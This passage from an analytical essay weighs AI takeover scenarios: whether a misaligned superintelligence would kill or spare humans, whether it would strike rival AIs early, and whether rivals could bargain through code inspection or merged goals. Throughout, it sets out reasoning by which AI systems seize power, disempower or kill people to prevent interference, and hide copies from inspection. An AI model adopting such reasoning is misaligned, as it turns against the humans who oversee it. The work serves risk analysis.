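Ryan Greenblatt comes to a similar view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks sparing people would set the AIs back mainly through delay, since they would have to expand their industry more carefully. He expects a delay of probably less than a month, which would reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth. If they kept people only as uploads, the loss might be about a trillionth.

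We can write the objection as a condition. Suppose sparing people means giving up a fraction *c* of everything the machine could ever have, and the machine values their survival at a fraction *w* of the value of having everything. It spares them if *w* is greater than *c*. If *c* is a billionth, any *w* above a billionth is enough.

But a tiny share may be an enormous amount. If a billion galaxies are within reach, a billionth of them is a whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. Imagine that sparing humanity means giving up that galaxy, and that a machine values each additional star as much as the last. If it would give up only a million stars to save humanity, it would let everyone die, because the galaxy has a hundred thousand times that many. A machine whose interest in further stars fades as it acquires more might give up the last galaxy in return for very little. So Christiano's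 objection is strong against machines whose desires become easier to satisfy as they gain resources, or that divide their resources among many aims. It is much weaker against a machine with one aim that it can always advance a little further.

Soares also replies that a machine that enjoyed having humans around might enjoy something else more, such as puppets it could make from the same matter. Its preferences would protect people only if it cared about the humans who exist and about their survival in a form they would recognise.

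Greenblatt also describes cases in which slight concern for humans would not save them. An impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay. Several AIs in an industrial race might be unable to slow down without losing ground to one another. An AI might also never get around to a very minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. Greenblatt guesses there is about a 70% chance that AIs would care enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion. Once he includes deaths from the takeover itself and the possibility that AIs would want to kill people, he estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs seize power, with about half of all people dying on average. Someone can therefore accept Christiano's objection and still expect billions of deaths. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and nobody has data that could confirm the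 figures.

### Whether people could get in its way

Besides resources, Soares gives another reason a superintelligence might kill humans, which is that they could build a second one if it left them alone. Humans might be helpless against the first superintelligence, but the second might be a real threat to it. He thinks it would be easier for the first to kill humans than to protect everything it owns from whatever they build next.

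*The Veto Variable* (2026) generalises part of this point by treating humans' ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to that agent, whatever its goal. It also concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction. The size depends on whether the two sides want different things. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each friend has complete power over the pizza, so nobody needs to disempower anyone else. People start to compete for power when they want different toppings and none will give way.

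Even if humans would never defer to a machine, it could stop them from building another without killing them, by seizing the chip factories and data centres or by watching everybody. Soares thinks such surveillance would be harder than killing, because people would try to evade it. But after taking over the world's industry, the machine could presumably run many superintelligent guards for every person, and the guards might use little energy compared with what it takes to feed the people.

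A machine might kill people to stop them from interfering, but one powerful enough to kill everyone without risk has little to fear from them. A machine with more to fear may be unable to kill them safely. The danger that it kills to prevent interference is therefore greatest when it can win a fight but isn't yet secure. Christiano and Greenblatt both expect a weaker AI to have more reason to kill, because it would find it harder to win or keep power by other means. Whether intelligence would give a machine enough power to win at all depends partly on what governments could do to stop it.

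### Killing and losing control

The killing argument concerns deaths that nobody wants for their own sake. If a machine killed people to stop them from building a competitor, the killing would be deliberate, but the machine would drop the plan if it found an easier one. A machine could also want to kill people for its own sake, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training that it ended up with strong and strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely and guesses that it adds a 4% chance of extinction after a takeover.

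A superintelligence that did not care about people could kill them as a side effect of its industry, without ever considering them. Industry gives off heat, and the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If machines on Earth released as much heat as the planet now absorbs from the Sun, the average surface temperature would rise from 15 °C to about 70 °C, according to a simple calculation.

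People could also survive and lose all control over their future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a superintelligence that gives humanity a fixed share of resources and looks after people as well as that share allows. Their lives might be comfortable, perhaps more so than most lives today. But Greenblatt points out that a machine with only slight concern for people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter. Neither arrangement would necessarily count as toleration, because the survivors might not be free to act. If the machine scanned and uploaded people's brains without their consent, Greenblatt would count that as death unless they would accept it on reflection.

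### How humans treat other species

Humans are our closest example of beings far more intelligent than their neighbours, and they have rarely wanted to wipe out a species for its own sake. In the nineteenth century the government of Tasmania paid a bounty for killing thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for attacks on sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. This looks like an example of the interference premise. The dodo's extinction was even less intentional, and happened largely because settlers cleared its forests and brought in rats and pigs, which ate its eggs.

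Some species have stayed numerous because they are useful to people, but they aren't free. More than a billion cattle are alive because people want meat, milk and leather. Soares thinks they survive because people can't yet turn the same matter into something they would like better, and that their population might collapse if laboratories learn to grow good meat. The horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around.

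Other relationships are more encouraging. Beekeepers look after bees, which pollinate crops. In Ethiopia, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and generally leave alone the young monkeys, which they could easily eat. These relationships resemble trade, and humans may or may not have a comparable service to offer a superintelligence. Pets and nature reserves support Christiano's view more directly, because people keep them mainly out of affection or concern and spend much more than a trillionth of their income on them.

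Humans ignore most species, including most plankton and deep-sea worms. They leave the deep sea mostly alone because they can do little with it, and mining companies are already interested in the sea floor. A being that could take apart the Sun would find far more places worth using. That weakens the optimists' argument that a superintelligence would probably ignore humans just as humans ignore most other species.

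Human treatment of animals is an imperfect guide to how a superintelligence would treat people, and some of the differences put people in more danger than animals while others put them in less. Humans evolved to care for their young and companions, and some of that sympathy extends to animals, but a machine might have none. Humans also have a selfish reason to keep ecosystems going, because they need living soil and breathable air, while a machine running on sunlight and silicon would not. But people, unlike animals, can explain what they want and agree to terms, which makes them easier to deal with. They could also build a second superintelligence, which makes them more dangerous to leave alone.

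Conservation also tends to protect species more than individuals. Wardens cull deer when there are too many for a forest, and a few hundred animals may be enough to call a species saved. If a superintelligence cared about humanity that way, it could let nearly everyone die and consider humanity preserved.

### If people have nothing it wants, or cannot interfere

Suppose the machine wants nothing that people use, perhaps because it prefers to live around another star, and its industry doesn't harm them. It then has a reason to kill them only while they might get in its way. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more secure, and it is at least as good a reason to destroy their computer hardware instead. Most of the danger would come early, and people who survived that period would have little more to fear from the machine's indifference.

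If people could not interfere with a superintelligence but used something it wanted, its reason to kill them would be tiny but lasting. A wholly indifferent machine that acted on every small gain would still let them freeze. The outcome would depend on whether it cared enough about them to give up a billionth of its resources, or however much sparing them required.

If people have nothing the machine wants and cannot interfere with it, the argument gives no reason to expect the machine to kill them, even if it does not care about them.

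## Whether the first superintelligence would strike its rivals

A rival superintelligence would itself be a threat to the first one, while people would be a threat mainly because of what they might build. Even if the first had taken over the world's factories and guarded its computers so well that no human army could capture them, a second with different aims might still break in. The first would then lose everything it had secured and the chance to carry out its plans for the following billions of years.

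This gives the first superintelligence a reason to strike early. While engineers are still training a rival, removing it may only mean deleting some files. Once the rival has copied itself to computers all over the world, removing it may be impossible.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's definition as quoted by Takahashi, means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Takahashi's own definition requires an effective countermeasure to every move the opponents could make. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction. A machine that could wipe out its rival but would not survive the retaliation has no decisive advantage.

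An agent with such an advantage could create a singleton by disabling its competitors and stopping anyone from building new ones. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), summarises Bostrom's reasons why a human organisation might hold back. Its leaders might be content with limited gains, follow rules other than getting as much as possible, doubt that the plan would work, or fail to get their own people to act together. Bostrom expects these reasons to restrain an AI less. Wu finds this plausible but replies that for a system with several goals, the plan that serves them best overall may not involve controlling the world.

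The closest historical case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats it as a chance to create a singleton, which American strategists seriously discussed but the country did not take. Wu thinks the United States was never far enough ahead of the Soviet Union to dominate it. If Wu is right, the case is little evidence of what an agent with a decisive advantage would do.

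### The race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model to work out when one AI system would eliminate the others and when several would survive. It covers systems that seek power, plan strategically and can improve themselves. They need not be superintelligent at the start, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect any survivor to become so. In the simplest version there are two systems, a leader that attacks and a laggard that defends, and four lengths of time matter:

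- Takeoff time (*T*) starts when a system comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and has the capacity to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (*L*) separates the start of the leader's takeoff from the start of the laggard's.
- Attack time (*A*) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (*D*) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

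An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a system with no defence in place. It need not involve violence. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack at *T* + *A*, and the laggard has its defence ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. One power results if the attack comes first:

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, or simply *A* < *L* + *D*

The table works through two cases, with times in days. The first takes its figures from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, and the second is invented.

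| Case | Lag | Attack | Defence | Lag + defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead | 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | One power |
| Short lead | 5 | 30 | 10 | 15 | Several powers |

With the long lead, the attack comes 54 days before the laggard finishes its takeoff, so it does not help that the laggard could prepare a defence in half the time an attack takes. With the short lead, the laggard is ready 15 days before the leader can attack.

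Takeoff time does not directly affect the outcome because it delays both systems equally, although people often assume that a fast takeoff favours a single winner. But takeoff speed can still matter indirectly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that systems which are already very advanced when they finish takeoff will attack and defend faster. This makes a given lead a bigger advantage. Suppose that in the short-lead case both systems become five times as fast, while the lag stays at 5 days. An attack then takes 6 days and a defence takes 2, so the leader wins, because 6 is less than 5 + 2.

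Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to get a probability from rough expectations. One power is certain to result if the lag is longer than the attack time, or if the defence time is. They imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and defences to take about half as long as attacks. Such a person might assign these probabilities to the six possible orderings:

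| Longest to shortest | Probability | One power? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Possibly |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Possibly |

The four certain cases add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader can also win when attacking takes longest. If an attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and a defence takes 5, the attack still arrives a day before the defence is ready. The figure illustrates the method and is only as reliable as the expectations used to calculate it. Someone who expects short lags, slow attacks and quick defences would get a much lower figure.

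Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use computer security to make a provisional case that attacks will be faster than defences. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The attacker's flaw will still be open 99 times in 100. Even if each finds 90, the attacker will almost certainly have found at least one that the defender missed. But if the defender finds and repairs all 100, the attack fails. Small investments therefore favour attackers, while very large ones may favour defenders, and a superintelligence might be able to make investments that large.

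### What the model assumes

The simplest version makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader can only attack or pursue other goals, and the laggard can only defend or pursue other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Each knows which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two systems.
5. An attack succeeds if the target has no finished defence and fails otherwise.
6. There is only one round.
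7. Each decides without knowing what the other has decided.
8. They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work out what happens when the leader chooses whether to attack. Let *V* be how much it values a successful attack, *F* a failed one, and *N* leaving the laggard alone. If *p* is its estimated chance of success, attacking has the higher expected value when

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

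Suppose the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and failure at 50. It then attacks if its chance of success is above 20%. If severe retaliation lowers the value of failure to −100, it needs a chance above 80%. If failure is still worth 50 but peace is worth 95, almost as much as victory, it needs a chance above 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, and that the laggard will almost always defend because it has everything to lose.

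Little changes if both systems can choose freely among attacking, defending and pursuing other goals. The laggard could try to strike first, but it would succeed against a defending leader only if *L* + *A* < *D*, and the leader might disable the laggard while it was preparing.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a larger difference. A system that suspects a hidden rival is ahead has less reason to expect its attack to succeed and more reason to build a defence. Having more rivals also discourages attacks, since the attacker has to beat all of them to rule alone. If it has a 92% chance against each and the outcomes are independent, it has a 66% chance of beating five and a 43% chance of beating ten. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. But if all ten rivals share a software flaw, one method might disable them together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect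 variety among AI systems to make a single power less likely.

They keep most of the remaining assumptions, some of which make a strike look more decisive than it would probably be. A real attack might destroy most of a rival's copies but leave a few hidden ones to retaliate later. So the leader would have to compare the risk of a long war with the benefits of leaving its rival alone.

The bargaining assumption matters most. If the two systems could agree on a division of resources that both preferred to fighting, the inequality would show who would win a fight, but not that they would fight. The leader would probably get the larger share, and both would survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt such a deal would hold, because each side has reasons to misrepresent its strength and the leader could still gain by attacking after the laggard made concessions. They acknowledge that large gains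 from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word.

Ted Chiang's 1991 short story "Understand" imagines such a conflict between two posthumans. This summary is based on *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*. A drug makes two men, Greco and Reynolds, vastly more intelligent than anyone else. Greco wants knowledge for its own sake, while Reynolds wants to use it to improve the world. They are the only people who can follow each other's thoughts, and they share their discoveries before they fight. Greco tries to burst the blood vessels in Reynolds's brain, but Reynolds improvises a defence within a second. Reynolds has already planted clues in Greco's mind, and he kills Greco by speaking the one word that makes him piece the clues together.

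In the model's terms, Reynolds can defend faster than Greco can attack, while Greco has no defence against an attack he did not foresee. But the story is fiction. The two fail to reach an agreement because Chiang wrote it that way, which is no evidence that two such minds would fail in reality.

### Whether anyone would get far enough ahead

Wu expects that no system will necessarily get far enough ahead to dominate, so several powers could persist. Turning a breakthrough into power takes time, and competitors can use that time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody exploded an atomic bomb until July 1945. Competitors with the same scientific knowledge may make the same breakthrough, and they usually need less time to build the power to resist than the leader needs to build the power to dominate.

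Takahashi adds that a slight advantage in speed or foresight is not enough. Many problems get exponentially harder as they grow, so a large increase in computing power can bring only a small increase in foresight. In a game with ten options at each turn, for example, checking every possibility one move further ahead takes ten times as much computation. A machine with a thousand times its rival's computing power could look only three moves further ahead. But Takahashi allows that an agent might gain a temporary advantage by luck and make it permanent before the others caught up.

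Weaker systems could also join forces. If the leader controls 40% of the world's military strength and two others control 30% each, it can beat either one but not both together. The others would have good reason to cooperate if they expected the leader to attack them one at a time.

Fast self-improvement might turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. If each new generation of AI takes four months to train, a developer seven weeks ahead cannot finish an extra generation before its competitor finishes the current one. But if both systems double their capabilities every week, the leader is always seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as capable, although its lead in time stays at seven weeks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of takeoff would matter again if an attack's chance of success depended on relative strength.

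The leading developers were close together in 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index of AI capability. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next 17 leading models, up to June 2026, led for a median of about seven weeks. Later that year, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. According to Epoch AI, the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress.

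By late November, even the order of the top two models depended on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. Users who compare answers side by side also see little difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists four companies within 22 points of one another in March on a rating system borrowed from chess. By the standard chess formula, a 22-point gap means people would prefer the higher-rated company's answer about 53% of the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts models that anyone can download about four months behind the best closed ones.

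These figures support the claim that leads are short, but they understate how long one company can stay ahead. Epoch AI counts the days until any better model appears, including one from the same developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for 194 days. The count also starts at a model's release, and the developer may have had the model for some time before that.

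Even a short lead may be enough to produce a single power. In the model, several powers survive only if an attack takes longer than the lag and the defence combined, so with a seven-week lag, an attack would have to take at least seven weeks longer than a defence. That is plausible if the leader must first build factories or win political support, but much less plausible if a few days of hacking would be enough. With the times from the short-lead case above, 30 days for an attack and 10 for a defence, a seven-week lead would also produce a single power, because 30 is less than 49 + 10. The closeness of the race in 2026 is therefore good evidence against a single power only if conquest is slow, and it is evidence about systems that fall well short of superintelligence.

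### Which outcome would be safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI system has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a ten per cent chance that it shares those values. If many systems survive, about ten per cent of them will share those values, and those systems could speak up for people and perhaps protect them. People might also have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do.

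This argument works best if the systems' values vary independently. If each of 20 systems independently has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But developers may use similar training methods, and a shared flaw could affect every system. In the extreme case, either all 20 share humanity's values or none do, and the chance of any ally is 10% however many survive.

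Even AIs that don't care about people might protect them. Wu suggests that an AI would try to prevent human extinction if it expected extinction to benefit its competitors more than itself. The same reasoning could lead an AI to kill people who were useful to its competitors.

The main danger of having several powers is that people could get caught in the crossfire. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between superintelligences, and that a high enough risk of such a war would make a single power the safer gamble. Suppose a single superintelligence would be safe for people with probability *a*. Several would be safe with probability *s* if they avoided a lasting war, the chance of such a war is *w*, and nobody would survive it. Several powers are then safer when

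*s*(1 − *w*) > *a*

If *a* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.4, several powers are safer than one unless the chance of a lasting war exceeds 75%. If developers get much better at alignment, so that *a* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.7, a 15% chance of such a war is enough to make one power safer. Someone who trusts developers to align their systems therefore has less reason to want several powers.

Peaceful competition could also harm people, because systems that spend energy on human welfare may gradually lose ground to systems that don't. A singleton would not face this pressure because it would have no rivals.

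Much also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If one hostile system could kill everyone before the others could stop it, each additional system would add to the danger, even if many of the others were allied with people. If defence is easier, those allies could contain a hostile system. Easy attacks would also make several superintelligences less likely to go on coexisting.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest several ways to make a single power less likely, including limiting the resources available to AI systems. In their example, the leader's attack takes 100 days and the laggard's defence takes 50, but the laggard starts 51 days later, so the leader wins by a day. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the laggard is ready after 126. They are less sure about encouraging more AI projects, which would shorten the lag but make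 it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking systems, or to find and disable dangerous ones.

They are more confident about helping developers find and repair security flaws before a system begins to act on its own. This would give every laggard a head start on its defence and could also make it harder for a misaligned AI to take power from people. But it would protect a misaligned laggard just as effectively as a friendly one, even from a leader that shared humanity's values.

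## Whether rival superintelligences could make and keep bargains

If one machine aimed to turn the galaxy into paperclips and another aimed to turn it into pencils, they could take half the stars each and skip the race between attack and defence. Human states are in a similar position because no court above them can enforce their promises. Political scientists have worked out in some detail when states can settle a dispute without fighting.

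### Why some peaceful split beats war

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because wars destroy lives and wealth, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting, not just that a state expected to gain from the war.

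Suppose A and B both want a pot worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pot, A wins with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. War is then worth:

- 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A
- 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B

The two sides would get 80 between them by fighting and 100 by dividing the pot peacefully. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting would. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are the two sides' costs as fractions of the pot, A's share can be anything from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, a range as wide as the two costs combined.

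This peace doesn't depend on goodwill, because B's ability to fight is what secures it at least 30. If A were certain to win at no cost, the range would shrink to a single point, with A getting 100 and B getting nothing.

The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling, and that the pot can be divided. A machine might break the second assumption. Suppose A's project needs 90% of the pot and anything less is useless to it. A would then prefer a 60% chance of winning everything to a guaranteed 70%, which is the most B will offer. Fearon compares a leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. But engineers could accidentally build a machine with such tastes.

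A lottery could help when an aim is all-or-nothing or a prize can't be divided. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. A draw that gives A the whole pot 60% of the time is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both do better than they would by fighting. But the loser of the draw has to hand over everything even though it could still fight, which is why Powell (2006) treats disputes over indivisible prizes as commitment problems.

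The range of possible deals also depends on how much a war would harm the machines themselves. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) point out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict people would find terrible might do the AI systems little harm by their own standards. If a war did each machine 1 unit of harm instead of 10, perhaps because both had backups and neither cared about cities, A's share would have to fall between 59 and 61. A deal would still be possible, but a small mistake about the odds could make them miss it.

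### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Suppose A and B must divide resources worth 100. If they fight instead, the winner takes everything and each side loses 10 in the war. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, so it will not accept less than 70. B puts its own at 0.6, so it will not accept less than 50. Together they demand 120, which is more than there is to divide. In general, no deal is possible when the two estimates add up to more than 1 and the excess is larger than the combined losses from war, measured as a share of the resources.

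Two fully rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so Fearon concludes that rational disagreement must come from private information. Sharing that information could resolve the disagreement, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength because it gets a better deal if the other thinks it is strong. Revealing a plan of attack may also ruin it.

Bluffing can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose again that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but that A doesn't know whether B's losses from war would be 10 or 30. A makes one final demand. If it demands 70, B accepts either way. If it demands 90, B accepts only if its losses would be 30, and otherwise they fight and A gets 50. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's losses would be 30, demanding 90 brings it 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 on average, so it demands 90 and accepts a 30%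 risk of war. B could announce that its losses would be only 10, but it would say so even if they would be 30. Fearon proves that in a model much like this one, prior announcements leave the risk of war unchanged.

Sometimes fighting is the only convincing way to show strength. Fearon mentions small nations such as Finland, which may fight a losing war against a larger power to show that they are hard to subdue. None of this predicts when a particular war will happen. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a given war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

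### When one side is about to get stronger

Rivals with perfect information could still fight if power were shifting between them. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and both know that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. A could then expect 80 from fighting, so B could expect at most 20 from any deal. B can expect 30 from fighting now. A would gladly promise B 35 next year, because keeping 65 is better for A than the 50 it could expect from a war now. But A cannot bind itself to keep that promise, so B attacks.

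B is sure to prefer war now only if A's chance of winning will rise by more than the combined losses from war, which are 0.2 here. If A's chance rose only to 0.75, B might get as much as 35 later and could decide to wait.

A could also try to pay in advance. In Fearon's full model, a new pot arrives every period, a war decides who gets all the later ones, and A can let B have the whole of the present one. Let *p*₁ be A's chance now, *p*₂ its chance from the next period on, *b* B's cost of war as a fraction of one period's pot, and δ the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with this one. B still attacks when

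δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)²

If the chances are 0.6 and 0.9 and the cost is 0.1, a B that weights the next period at 0.5 takes the payment, because the left side is negative. A more patient B, with a weight of 0.9, attacks, because the left side is 0.21 and the right side is only 0.001. A superintelligence with plans for billions of years would presumably be very patient and therefore hard to buy off.

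Fearon stresses that B fights because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't think A wicked or expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but in Fearon's view the promise was not worth making because nobody could have enforced it. He thinks the fear made Germany more willing to risk war but was not the war's only cause.

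A rising power can sometimes keep the peace by giving its rivals part of what it gains. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century states that gained territory often let their neighbours gain some too. A superintelligence could similarly share computer chips with its rivals, if chips are what makes it stronger.

A large advantage from striking first can also prevent a bargain. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to an open gunfight. In the example with the pot, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A can expect 65 by striking first and B can expect 45, which add up to 110, so no division of 100 will keep both from attacking. Fearon doubts that this alone has started wars between states, since they had usually lived for years with the same weapons before fighting. Software that could disable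 a rival within seconds might give the side that strikes first a much larger advantage than any army has had.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists information gaps and commitment problems among seven risk factors for groups of advanced AI systems. Optimists reply that machines have a remedy governments lack, because one program can read another's code.

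The prisoner's dilemma shows how this might work. As before, each player gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each player now submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses the move. Suppose A submits CliqueBot, which keeps the peace if the other program is identical to itself and attacks otherwise.

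1. If B submits CliqueBot too, each program finds a match and keeps the peace, and each side gets 3.
2. If B submits anything else, A's program notices the difference and attacks.
3. B then gets 1 if its own program attacks and 0 if it doesn't. Both are worse than 3, so B does best to submit CliqueBot, and the same reasoning holds for A.

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium when neither side can gain by replacing its own program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, back to papers from the 1980s. The idea is brittle, since two peaceful programs would go to war even if they differed only in the name of a variable.

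*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a more flexible program, DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will keep the peace with it. If it finds none, it attacks. Earlier work by Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two DupocBots will keep the peace with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will, which seems to leave both waiting.

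Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains this. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs keep the peace. If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find that proof and keep the peace, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and the two programs find the proof and keep the peace.

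A simpler method uses a program described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). With a small probability, the program keeps the peace without checking its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. If that probability is 5% and two of these programs meet, they produce a chain of nested simulations that ends after 20 programs on average. The last program keeps the peace, so all the others do too. A program that always attacks would get 5 when its opponent keeps the peace and 1 when its opponent copies the attack, for an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 3 for peace. With three players, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, so the computation could grow without end.

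Reading each other's code makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone. An equilibrium can also be lopsided. In the example with the pot of 100, A could submit a program that fights unless B's program hands over 69, and B would do best to accept the remaining 31. Still, more transparency seems to help. When Duclaux and colleagues gave programs partial information about each other, the programs cooperated more as they got more information.

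Language models can already play a crude version of this game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 short programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time even when the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. They then told copies of another model, Kimi K2, to be cooperative, to be deceptive or simply to maximise their score, and had them write programs to play against each other. In a simulation of which types would spread, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while the score-maximisers took over in a game about collecting coins on a grid. These models are well behind those of late 2026, but the result agrees with the theory that transparency allows more than one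 outcome.

### Merging goals and building a successor

Two superintelligences could go further than reading each other and combine their aims, which some writers call a values handshake. The two would build a third system, give it a goal that reflects both of their goals in proportion to their power, and hand everything over to it.

If the successor adds up the two goals with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each machine values every star equally, then a star counts for 0.6 if it goes to A and 0.4 if it goes to B. The successor would therefore give A every star. To get the 60–40 split they wanted, it could instead maximise the product *x*^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4, where *x* is A's share of the stars. This product is largest when *x* is 0.6. A merger can also do better than a split when the goals are compatible. If A wants digits of pi and B wants a galaxy without suffering, the successor could give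 both of them nearly everything.

This would avoid the power shift. Once the successor controls the factories and weapons, A has no forces of its own that could grow, and whether its earlier promise is kept no longer depends on what A later wants.

An agent could get a similar effect by changing its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might do this to bargain and promise more effectively. If A came to want B to have 40 as an end in itself, A would have no reason to take the 40 back. Bostrom expected most agents to protect their present goals, but A might accept the change if the alternative was a war. The method works only if B can see at least part of A's goals.

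The handover is dangerous because if A disarms a day before B, B rules the world in the meantime. They could instead disarm in hundreds of small steps, each changing the odds of winning a war by too little to justify the losses from fighting one. Fearon finds something similar for territory, where this kind of war can occur only if even the smallest possible transfer of land would greatly change the odds.

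Both sides would also have to reveal their strength to set the weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the theory to private information by letting agents set conditions for disclosing it. A could agree to reveal its weapons only if B's program will reveal B's in return and will not use the information to demand more.

### What inspection could miss

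The mathematics assumes that each program receives the other's real code. In practice, B might show A one program and run another. A would have to inspect the hardware, but B might have altered the chips or the instruments A uses to test them. Even if everything A sees is genuine, B could have a second copy in a bunker with different instructions, and A could hardly prove that nothing of the kind exists.

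Today's AI systems are also much harder to understand than a ten-line program, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. Nobody can yet reliably work out a system's plans from those numbers. A superintelligence might be far better at working out a rival's plans, but the rival would be correspondingly better at hiding them.

A bargain can survive imperfect inspection. If A's chance of winning is 0.6, a split of 55–45 beats war for both. If B has a hidden copy that lowers A's chance to 0.5, both would accept any share for A from 40 to 60, which includes 55, so B still has no reason to fight over the split. If B's hidden reserve lowered A's chance to 0.3, B would do better to fight than to let A keep 55. So A needs enough access to rule out a large hidden reserve, and how much access that takes depends on how much damage a small reserve could do.

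### Racing to commit first

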